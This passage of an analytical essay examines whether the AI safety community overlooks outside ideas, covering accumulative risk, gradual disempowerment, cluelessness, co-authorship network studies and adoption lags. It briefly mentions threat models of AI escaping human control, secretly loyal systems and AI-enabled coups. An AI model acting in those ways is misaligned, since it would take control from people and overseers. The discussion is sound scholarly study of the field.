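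Some insiders then took up the sociotechnical argument and credited its source. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on a November 2023 meeting between safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability, which Lazar helped to organise. Sixteen months later, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) proposed studying AI systems as parts of larger social systems in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, and cited Lazar and Nelson for the approach. Those colleagues included Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger, who also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment". Insiders therefore took up the argument in under two years, although writing a research agenda is much easier than changing what funders pay for.

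Concern about the power of AI companies reached the AI safety community mostly through the work of Davidson and his co-authors on coups, rather than through the AI ethics literature. That literature already offered reasons to distrust AI companies, but it contained little about secretly loyal systems.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Many AI ethics scholars think the safety community has done more than overlook their arguments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers who work on the risks of AI criticized it sharply, saying it focused on speculative dangers and ignored harm the industry was already doing.

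In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) collected the arguments on both sides and warned that neither camp is as uniform as its opponents suppose. According to the distraction objection, regulators, funders and students have limited time and money, and talk of extinction draws them away from people whom algorithms are already hurting. Some critics add that this talk benefits companies by making their products seem impressive. Others suspect that comfortable people worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would affect them too.

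Safety researchers reply that their critics often dismiss the danger without an argument, and that dealing only with present harms could be futile if a catastrophe follows. Bristow and colleagues favour a more conciliatory reply, that the two concerns share causes and remedies. Competition makes companies release products too early, whether the result is a biased hiring tool or a system that nobody can control. Companies seldom have to answer for the damage in either case. A law requiring outside tests before release could catch both problems, and people in both camps support many of the same policies.

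This reply works well for laws but less well for grants. An inspector can check a model for racial bias and for help with bioweapons on the same visit, but a foundation that pays a researcher to look for hidden goals cannot spend the same money on people who have lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm. The reply also does not resolve the main disagreement. According to Bristow and colleagues, much of the dispute comes from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will consider money spent on preventing it wasted, even if the two sides support many of the same policies.

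In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. This counts against the objection as a claim about public opinion. Legislators and foundations may behave differently, since their agendas and budgets are limited.

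Other critics object to the policies that the language of safety encourages. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, discussed a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris tried to widen the term "AI safety" to include threats to individuals and communities. Chen thought the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* makes a related complaint about chip restrictions. Fear of catastrophe makes a Chinese win in an AI race seem more alarming, so the restrictions begin to look like safety measures, even though the tension they cause may raise the risk, as it does in the racing model.

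### Ordinary harms that accumulate

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher then at Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that present harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. If she is right, the two camps have less to argue about. She contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where emissions that each seem trivial add up to a significant total.

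Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, which Ludwig von Bertalanffy and Jay Forrester developed decades before anyone applied it to AI risk. The analyst follows a disturbance as it spreads through connected parts of a system, grows through feedback, and pushes the whole system past a threshold. A small trading error, for example, can set off a chain of automated sales. Kasirzadeh applies this method to the economy, politics and the military. Governments that use AI to watch their citizens may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

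Her main illustration is set in 2040, when AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and few people trust their government. An AI-driven cyberattack, which a healthier society might have survived, then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into war.

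Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have often collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains how a collapse could become global, but she needs a further argument that nobody could rebuild afterwards. Bias and breaches of privacy are also only part of the cause in her example. The trigger is a cyberattack of a kind that safety researchers already fear, and the background includes AI-designed pathogens. She acknowledges that researchers still have to test the hypothesis, and suggests computer simulations.

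Kasirzadeh recommends keeping central control over the most advanced systems, as with nuclear materials. She would add a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would also give research on how social harms compound as much attention as research on superintelligence. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses her distinction to argue that lost jobs and growing inequality belong in AI safety because they could destabilise society.

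Such risks are also harder to notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that investigators can start from a single incident, whereas an accumulative risk may appear only as a pattern across many uses and decisions. Researchers who learn from incidents will therefore tend to miss accumulative risks.

"Gradual Disempowerment" appeared a year after Kasirzadeh's paper and makes a similar argument. It quotes her paper in its survey of related work, so Kulveit and colleagues knew of her argument before they published, and the resemblance is not simply a case of independent discovery. They also cite Christiano and Critch, who had described slow routes to catastrophe before Kasirzadeh did. She cites neither Christiano's 2019 essay nor Critch, and says in a footnote that nobody had yet distinguished between decisive and accumulative catastrophe when discussing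 existential risk from AI.

Most likely, two lines of thought developed separately, one inside the community from 2019 and one in academic philosophy, and Kulveit and colleagues brought them together in January 2025. However, a missing citation is weak evidence that an author had not read something, and Kasirzadeh thanks several people who work on AI governance. The two sides also use Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks differently. Kasirzadeh cites its warning about a superintelligence that annihilates humanity, while Kulveit and colleagues cite a passage on "whimpers", in which human values slowly erode.

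The two arguments are also less alike than they first appear:

| | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Many harms weaken society | Institutions stop needing people |
| Is a shock necessary? | Yes | No |
| How society looks beforehand | Unstable and distrustful | Possibly rich and orderly |
| Main remedy | Monitor harms across sectors | Preserve people's influence |

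Later writers have blurred this difference. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a single category for "gradual or accumulative" loss of control. It defines this category as ending in a critical event, as Kasirzadeh does, but illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* also groups the two together. A planner who does the same could miss the case in which nothing looks wrong.

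### Effects nobody can foresee

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued against an assumption behind all the ideas so far, that people can tell at least roughly whether an action would help. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman and so becomes partly responsible for her distant descendant, Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out his reasoning. Many actions affect which people will later exist. Those people affect who exists after them, so the consequences spread without limit and nobody can trace them. The consequences that anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

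Lenman meant this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. G. E. Moore had raised the problem in 1903, but he suggested the effects of an action might fade with time. Lenman's argument about who will exist gives a reason to think they do not fade.

In 2016 the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves separated the harmless cases from the serious ones. Write the expected benefit of an action as

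B = F + U

where F is the part that people can foresee and U is the rest. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. You may delay a driver and so change which child he later fathers, and that child could turn out to be a tyrant. But not helping could produce a tyrant just as easily. With no reason to favour either possibility, U is zero on average and F decides the matter. Greaves called this simple cluelessness.

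In complex cluelessness there are reasons on both sides, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Paying for mosquito nets saves children, but it also changes population size, economic growth and how much a government does for its citizens. Some of those changes may be good and others bad, and the good and bad are not symmetrical. Suppose, using invented numbers, that F is 5 and we know only that U lies between −40 and 60. The total then lies between −35 and 65, so the action might do more harm than good. Raising F to 6 does not help, because the range still includes zero. An AI safety grant can present the same problem, since the research might prevent a disaster or might make AI more useful and so speed up its arrival.

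Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that Greaves's distinction holds, which would make even the simple cases troubling. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman on the EA Forum, defends ordinary estimates of expected value and adds that people can know what matters without being able to track it reliably. Another answer is statistical. Some kinds of action may do good on average even if nobody can follow the effects of a single one, just as an insurer can make money without predicting when any one customer will die. This is much more reassuring about keeping promises, which people have done billions of times, than about building the first superintelligence.

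Greaves's planner at least has a list of possible effects. Recent work adds the further problem of unawareness, where a planner has never thought of some of the most important effects. Joe Roussos presented the problem in a set of slides in 2021, and David Thorstad and Anthony DiGiovanni developed it in 2025. Greaves and MacAskill illustrated it with a medieval philanthropist who wanted to improve the distant future. Such a person might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever considering that science could transform the world.

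Greaves and MacAskill do not think unawareness defeats longtermism. They compare it to ordinary ignorance, which does not stop people from acting sensibly on the information they have. They also suggest adding a catch-all entry to the calculation for everything the planner has not thought of, but it is hard to decide what number to give it. The history of technology may suggest that unforeseen effects are mostly harmful. But people may notice reasons against acting more easily than reasons for it, in which case the reasons they have missed would mostly favour action.

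Bostrom's deliberation ladders already implied much of this, since a plan that has reversed many times will probably reverse again. How much this should worry a planner depends partly on how many considerations remain to be found. Someone who accepts the maturity explanation has less reason to worry about the next step than someone who thinks whole disciplines are still unsearched.

The Global Priorities Institute included unawareness in its research agenda in 2024. No major AI safety funder has clearly changed its grants because of either problem, and it is not obvious what a funder should do instead, since doing nothing also has unforeseeable effects. The usual response is to preserve options and improve people's ability to decide later. Critics answer that this, too, helps only if people later use those options well.

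### Four more records

| Entry | Digital minds | Values and corporate power | Accumulating harms | Unforeseeable effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI systems could matter morally, so people could wrong them | AI carries the values of the people who supply its text and build it, and better engineering alone does not fix this | Everyday AI harms can weaken society until a shock destroys it | Unforeseeable effects can leave it unknown whether an action does more good than harm |
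| First statement | Putnam, 1964 | Bender, Gebru and co-authors, 2021 | Kasirzadeh, 2024 | Lenman, 2000 |
| First full strategic argument | Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015 | Lazar and Nelson, 2023 | Kasirzadeh, 2024 | Greaves, 2016 |
| Adoption | By 2021 at FHI; by 2024 at Anthropic | Partial, by 2025 | Partial, by 2025 | Studied by a neighbouring institute, seldom acted on |
| First author by discipline | Outside (philosophy) | Outside (linguistics and computer science) | Outside (philosophy) | Outside (philosophy) |
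| First author by network | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The entry for values is the easiest to dispute. If the claim were only that somebody must decide whose values an AI serves, Yudkowsky would have stated it in 2004, and the idea would count as coming from inside the AI safety community. If the claim were about technology in general, it would go back to science and technology studies in about 1980. For accumulating harms, a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen had already argued that present-day AI could make existential catastrophes more likely. Kasirzadeh cites it, and a reader who thinks it makes the same claim would date the first statement two years earlier.

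## How closed the community is and whether closure costs it ideas

Missing citations, such as Kasirzadeh's omission of Christiano, suggest that people with similar worries do not always read each other, but such omissions happen in every field. Showing that the core safety community is unusually closed would require evidence about whom its members work with, and showing that it misses ideas as a result would also require evidence that outsiders would have supplied some.

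### Who writes papers with whom

The largest measurement comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by the computer scientists Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on AI and machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or safety. They drew up 114 keywords for AI safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for AI ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". They then had a language model read the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that matched a keyword and discard those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

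The keywords also determine the labels. A paper is "pure safety" if all its matches come from the safety list, "pure ethics" if they all come from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. Authors get their labels from their papers in the same way. The author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
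| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one camp, with lower figures for each camp separately: 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. The total is higher because a collaboration between the camps counts once in the total but lowers both camps' figures. Suppose that, of 100 collaborations, 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. Then 83 of the 100 stay within a camp, compared with 47 of the 64 that involve a safety author and 36 of the 53 that involve an ethics author.

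If authors in two camps of about these sizes chose partners at random, roughly half of all collaborations would stay within a camp. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two null models, or randomized versions of it. One kept the links and shuffled the authors' labels, and the other kept the labels and each author's number of links but redrew the links at random. The real network was more divided than either, by a margin that chance would very rarely produce (p well below 0.01). Roytburg and Miller do not report the percentage of collaborations within camps in the random networks.

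Neither null model accounts for how the authors were labelled. Authors' labels come from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they would often share a label even in a field with no camps. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written one of these papers together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The collaborations that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side. A better test would be to shuffle the papers' labels, recompute the authors' labels, and measure how much of the division remains. Roytburg and Miller have published their data and code, so someone could run this test.

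That 51 per cent of authors are classed as mixed also suggests the two camps are not sealed off from each other. However, a single keyword is enough for that label, so a safety researcher who once wrote about misinformation would qualify. The labels may exaggerate the contact between the camps as well as the distance.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate two authors, where one step joins people who have written a paper together. This table gives the share of pairs within reach of each other:

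| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the labels were shuffled, 21.5 per cent of the pairs in the last column would be within five steps. The actual figure is 16.9 per cent, which is a real shortfall. Yet an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author. Ethics researchers are also far from one another, which may explain some of the distance between the camps.

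The evidence that the links between the camps are fragile is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. But they would lie on 52.9 per cent if the labels were random, so prolific authors connect the whole network, not just the two camps. Roytburg and Miller stress that the top group's share falls to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but the same happens in both random networks.

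All these figures describe a much larger group than the core safety community. The safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "jailbreaking", and many researchers who use those words have no connection with MIRI, LessWrong or Coefficient Giving. The size of the gap also depends on how safety is defined, since most of the ethics papers would count as safety papers under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broader definition.

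Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, technical reports and forums, so their study excludes much of the core community's own writing. It also does not include "Gradual Disempowerment", which appeared at a machine-learning conference, because they did not have that conference's 2025 proceedings. They compared safety only with ethics, so the study provides no evidence about economists or political scientists, who rarely publish at these conferences.

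They also acknowledge that people can learn from each other without writing papers together. Kulveit and colleagues used Tilly's work on states without co-authoring with him. The study is decent evidence of a social gap between two areas of computer science, but poor evidence about which arguments pass between them.

### What people inside the field report

Grants, offices and friendships hold the core community together, and counts of joint papers don't measure these ties. Transformer's article on insularity gives METR as one example. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Many researchers and funders live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where they share buildings,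 make friends and sometimes date each other. The article warns that people in such a small circle may mistake agreement for truth.

Closeness also makes the community faster. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, compared with three years in other fields. Someone who expects AI to change the world within a few years may get more use from an argument that spreads in a week than from a better one that takes a year.

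The clearest harm from closure in the article concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal calculations. Some researchers in language processing complained that newcomers to this work did not engage with mainstream academic conferences and so kept rediscovering known methods. This wastes time, but the newcomers still end up with the methods. The community would lose more if it never rediscovered an important argument that outsiders had already made, and complaints about rediscovery cannot show whether that has happened.

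Outsiders are partly responsible for the separation. David Krueger, a professor of AI at Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Because universities ignored the community for years, it had good reason to build its own forums and training programmes.

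But some of the separation is now a choice. Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tended to give three reasons for not publishing at machine-learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Only the first reason assumes that outsiders have little to add. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires even professional alignment researchers to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. This probably keeps out a lot of bad writing, but it also makes it harder for a labour economist with one good objection to be heard.

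Transformer has a conflict of interest, since its main funder, Coefficient, also funds much of the field. The article discloses this and still criticises people whom Coefficient supports. A greater weakness is that the article relies on interviews and examples. It notes that academics often marry each other too, and it gives no figures to show that AI safety is more closed than other small fields.

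In a separate set of interviews, 17 AI safety experts were asked what mistakes their movement had made. Eight thought it was too insular, and three said it had underrated public opinion and government policy. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, gave the example that technical researchers often assume people share a fixed set of "human values", whereas social scientists think norms arise from how people deal with each other. If she is right, a plan to give a powerful system the correct values once and for all has a flaw that a sociologist might notice quickly. The count of eight is not a poll result, because the interviewer had asked for criticism and experts who did not mention insularity may have had no view on it.

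### What researchers study and who pays them

Data on research topics might reveal neglected subjects more directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of academic papers in November 2023. They found 2,666 papers and added another 117 by following references to and from influential work. After reading them, they kept 383 and sorted them by the type of risk. From the most common to the least, the types were:

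1. noisy data and unusual cases
2. too little monitoring of what a system does
3. systems built to the wrong requirements
4. weak control, including goals that differ from people's preferences
5. unsafe behaviour while a system learns by trial and error
6. deliberate attacks on a system
7. conditions that change after training
8. undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk belong to the last and smallest group. Most published AI safety research is therefore not about the core community's main concern, which is another reason to be careful with Roytburg and Miller's figures.

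The list is weak evidence that safety researchers ignore economics and politics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that did not present safe algorithms as part of their motivation, so an article about wages or coups would have had little chance of inclusion. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and warned that this made their picture incomplete. MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts the risks named in earlier lists, can show which dangers writers mention, but not how many people work on them.

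Spending figures would be more useful if they showed what kinds of experts the money paid for. Transformer gives a total for Coefficient's grants to non-profits, universities and individual researchers but does not break it down by subject. A breakdown by cause would still not be enough, because a grant for AI safety can pay an economist or an engineer. A count of staff by discipline would help show whether the areas on MacAskill's list are as neglected as he believes.

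### Why a varied group might find more

None of this shows whether a more open community would have better ideas. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, each person starts with some plan and moves to better ones until they cannot see how to improve it further. When one member of a group gets stuck, another continues from the same plan. The group stops when nobody can improve on it. The theorem depends on four main assumptions:

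- Everyone agrees on how good each plan is, and nobody moves to a worse one.
- No single person always finds the best plan.
- For every plan except the best, somebody among the available people can improve on it.
- One type of person does better on average than any other type.

Hong and Page proved that if a crowd is large enough, a sufficiently big group chosen from it at random will do better than an equally big group of its best individuals. The best individuals in a very large crowd are all of the same type, so they get stuck in the same places.

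Suppose four plans are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and people are equally likely to start with any of them. Ann can get to the best plan from any plan except the one worth 3, where she is stuck, so she averages 3.75. Ben is stuck if he starts at 1 or 2 but can get from 3 to 4, so he averages 2.75. Two people like Ann working together still average 3.75, but Ann and Ben together always reach 4.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem has little content. She found an error in its original form and thought the corrected version followed almost immediately from its assumptions. Under those assumptions, the random group always includes someone who can make progress when the others are stuck, while the group of experts consists of copies of one person. She also thought Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.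 The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the simulations in 2019, but his defense does not make the theorem less dependent on its assumptions.

Thompson's criticism matters a great deal here because supporters of the maturity and narrow-attention explanations disagree about the third assumption. Someone who thinks few important arguments remain will deny that there is always an outsider who can improve the plan, and the theorem cannot show they are wrong because it assumes there is one.

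The first assumption does not fit AI strategy either. Each step in Bostrom's nanotechnology example looked like an improvement until the next one reversed it, and people who expect advanced AI this century rank plans differently from people who do not. A group gains nothing from having Ben if nobody in it can tell whether he has improved the plan. Still, the example of Ann and Ben is a fair warning to funders against choosing ten people for the same strength, since they may all miss the same things.

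### Outsiders who solve posted problems

Evidence from real research is more useful than the theorem. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems from 26 firms on InnoCentive, a company that posts other firms' research problems online and offers prizes for solutions. The firms' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of these problems, and the typical prize was $25,000. InnoCentive had up to 80,000 registered scientists, of whom 993 sent in solutions, and the firms judged 49 of the problems solved.

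One laboratory observed a disease process but could not explain what it meant for its toxicity research, even after consulting specialists. A scientist trained in protein crystallography, which studies protein structure, solved the problem with methods common in her own field.

Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the people who had submitted solutions, and 320 gave complete answers, including 39 winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). The odds of winning rose by 3.3 per cent with each extra point. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani treated as outsiders to the scientific establishment, were 23.4 per cent more likely to win than men. This may be partly because women entered less often, and only when they had an unusually good solution.

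The result for distance is not very strong. It was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded people who had worked in teams. Respondents rated their distance at 2.9 on average, where 4 meant the edge of their field, so few were complete outsiders. Almost three-quarters of the winners had adapted solutions that they or others had already developed. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspected that distance helps only up to a point, since people who know nothing relevant do not enter.

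Few problems in AI strategy are like these. A firm using InnoCentive describes its problem in two or three pages, says what a solution must do, and can test the solutions it receives. Nobody can test whether a merger of AI projects would prevent a catastrophe, and a crucial consideration often shows that the planner has been asking the wrong question. The study is more relevant to narrow questions with clear answers, such as how quickly a country could build its own chip factories, or what happened to armies that bought weapons from several suppliers. OscarD also suggested giving outsiders tightly defined questions, and the safety community already runs prize competitions that could include such questions.

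The low success rate also means that OscarD's search is only weak evidence that outsiders have nothing to offer. OscarD found nothing decisive in thirty essays by people who had not been given a problem. The 166 problems attracted roughly 1,640 solutions, of which 75 won. At that rate, a random batch of thirty would contain no winner about a quarter of the time.

### Newcomers after a leading scientist dies

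A field can also lose ideas if outsiders never try to enter it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for this effect in the life sciences. They identified 12,935 leading scientists from their grants, citations, patents and honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

Azoulay and his co-authors used a computer program to find the small subfields in which each of these scientists had worked. The program compared the words and subject headings of papers, without using data on citations or collaborations. The researchers then matched these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists had survived, and compared how the two groups changed over time. For example, if newcomers' annual output rose from 100 papers to 115 after a death, and from 100 to 106 in the matched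 subfields, the death would account for the extra nine. These numbers are invented.

After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and other researchers published more. In a 2015 version of the paper, Azoulay and his colleagues put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 per cent. The additional papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues were surprised that most of the additional papers came from people in other fields rather than from the scientist's rivals within the subfield.

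Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge leading scientists. Those scientists do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Even after a leading scientist died, fewer outsiders entered fields where researchers relied on a narrow set of ideas or techniques, where the scientist's collaborators were a close-knit group, or where those collaborators could limit access to funding and publication.

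This study is the most worrying of the three for people who want the core safety community to hear new arguments, because that community is close-knit and depends on a few funders. A political scientist with a good objection may decide it is not worth raising with strangers on LessWrong. If many do the same, the community will underestimate how many good objections exist. An 8.6 per cent increase is small, though. A subfield with fifty papers a year from non-collaborators would gain about four.

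Azoulay and his co-authors also warn against applying their results to fields that are organised differently. Biologists usually need grants, and the reviewers may be the people whose ideas they want to challenge. An economist can write about AI and growth for an economics journal without asking anyone in AI safety, as Nordhaus did. So in AI strategy, closure is more likely to delay the use of outside arguments than to stop people from making them. Human Rights Watch needed nobody's permission to publish its warning about autonomous weapons, but the safety community took up the idea only much later.

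## What the share of outside ideas shows

The core safety community took thirteen years to take up Human Rights Watch's warning about autonomous weapons, but that is only one idea. Across many ideas, the outside share is the fraction that someone outside the community stated first. The last column in this table of sixteen ideas applies the network rule to whoever wrote the first full strategic argument for each idea, who is often not the person who first stated it.

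| Idea | First statement | By discipline | By network | First full argument, by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1959 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Convergent instrumental goals | Omohundro, 2007 | Outside | Mixed | Mixed |
| Learned goals | Yudkowsky, about 2016 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Gradual loss of control | Cade, 1966 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Explosive growth | Hanson, 1998 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
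| Copied minds | Hanson, 1994 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Lost influence | Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Slow diffusion | Brynjolfsson and co-authors, 2017 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Racing | Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Structural risk | Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Outside | Mixed | Mixed |
| Chips | Hwang, 2018 | Outside | Outside | Mixed |
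| AI-enabled coups | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Digital minds | Putnam, 1964 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Values and corporate power | Bender, Gebru and co-authors, 2021 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Accumulating harms | Kasirzadeh, 2024 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Unforeseeable effects | Lenman, 2000 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| **Outside share** | | 14 of 16 (88%) | 13 of 16 (81%) | 7.5 of 16 (47%) |

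The totals count each mixed case as half. Counting them all as inside or all as outside gives a range of 75 to 88 per cent for first statements by network.

Insiders have a much better record in the last column. They wrote the first full argument for five of the twelve ideas that outsiders had stated first, and they share credit for a sixth, chips. Outsiders did not write the first full argument for any idea that insiders had stated first. A reader who cares more about full arguments than first mentions would call the record roughly even.

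These sixteen ideas were chosen rather than randomly sampled, because nobody has a complete list of strategy considerations. Twelve of them concern growth, conflict, politics, ethics or social harm, which outside fields have always studied, and choosing such subjects raises the outside share. Counted by network, that share is 88 per cent for those twelve and 63 per cent for the four ideas about machines taking control. Someone with other interests might have included the unilateralist's curse, the long reflection, and the advice to give extra attention to risks that could arrive early, all of which insiders seem to have stated first. Adding eight ideas of that kind would reduce the outside share to 13 in 24, or 54 per cent.

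The share also depends on the age of the ideas. Five of the outside ideas date from before 2000, when their authors had no AI safety community to belong to. Without those five, the share is 8 in 11, or 73 per cent.

### What each explanation predicts

How often insiders discover something new depends on how many of them are looking, where they look, and what remains to be found there. As a formula:

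D = E × Σ (aⱼ × Uⱼ × qⱼ)

D is the number of discoveries a year and E is the number of researchers. For each subject j, aⱼ is the share of attention it gets, Uⱼ is the number of undiscovered considerations in it, and qⱼ is how easy they are to find, measured as the fraction one full-time researcher would find in a year. Σ means adding up the results for all subjects.

Under the maturity explanation, U is small in every subject. Under the narrow-attention explanation, a is small in the subjects where U is large. Either way, the products are small, so D is low.

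Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty insiders give 90 per cent of their attention to familiar subjects and 10 per cent to neglected ones, and that q is 0.01 everywhere. Suppose also that some outsiders work only on the neglected subjects and find things as easily as the insiders do.

| | Maturity | Narrow attention |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered in familiar subjects | 2 | 1 |
| Undiscovered in neglected subjects | 2 | 11 |
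| Insiders' discoveries per year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, if they divide their attention equally | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Discoveries per year by 10 outsiders | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Outside share with 10 outsiders | 33% | 73% |
| Outside share with 30 outsiders | 60% | 89% |

The insiders make one discovery every two and a half years in both columns. If they divided their attention equally, they would discover three times as much under narrow attention but no more under maturity. The ten outsiders show the same difference because they already work on the neglected subjects, which is why a high outside share seems to favour narrow attention.

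However, a mature field can also have a high share of outside ideas. Schubert's version of maturity predicts a low share, but a community that had borrowed from outsiders until little was left to borrow would have a high one. Both versions imply that outsiders should now be running out of new ideas as well.

Outsiders by network were first to state five of the seven ideas that date from after 2015 and seven of the nine older ones, so their share shows no clear change. Three of the five appeared in 2017 and 2018, midway through the period when Daniel and his readers found nothing both new and major. Many of those readers might not have called the three ideas new, since each applied existing economics or policy research to AI. People also remember recent ideas more easily when they choose examples.

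The model can predict adoption lag if we add an assumption about reading. Suppose the community would take one year on average to notice a published argument in a subject that had all its attention, and proportionally longer in a subject that had less. The average wait is then 1/aⱼ years, which is two years for a subject with half the attention and ten years for one with a tenth. Narrow attention therefore predicts long lags in neglected subjects. If members of the community had helped to exhaust every subject, they must have read widely, so lags should be short.

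The community has fully adopted eight of the twelve ideas that outsiders stated first. Counting from 2000 for ideas older than that, adoption took roughly 0, 2, 7, 8, 13, 20, 21 and 21 years, with a median of about ten. The inside and mixed ideas that the community has adopted took three years or less. This difference is better evidence of narrow attention than the outside share is, because it doesn't depend on how many people work in other fields.

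The gap is partly misleading, though. An insider who writes about an idea is usually already being paid to work on it, so inside ideas have short lags almost by definition. The adoption dates are also the latest that the evidence allows. Growth has a lag of 21 years because the lag is counted to Open Philanthropy's 2021 report, but Yudkowsky had seen Hanson's announcement in 1998. A sensible planner may also ignore an argument until it becomes relevant. In 2000 there was no AI system that anyone could plausibly have wronged, so there was little reason to hire staff to think about Putnam's robots.

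### How much a few codes matter

A likelihood ratio shows how strongly a count favours one explanation over another. Suppose that each idea has a 60 per cent chance of coming from outside if attention is narrow and a 30 per cent chance if the field is mature. An outside idea is then twice as likely under narrow attention (0.6 ÷ 0.3), and an inside idea is four-sevenths as likely (0.4 ÷ 0.7). For k outside ideas among sixteen, the ratio is

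2ᵏ × (4/7)¹⁶⁻ᵏ

The last column in this table assumes a reader who began by thinking the two explanations equally probable.

| Outside ideas (k) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of narrow attention |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | about 1,500 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 36 | 97% |
| 8 | 2.9 | 74% |
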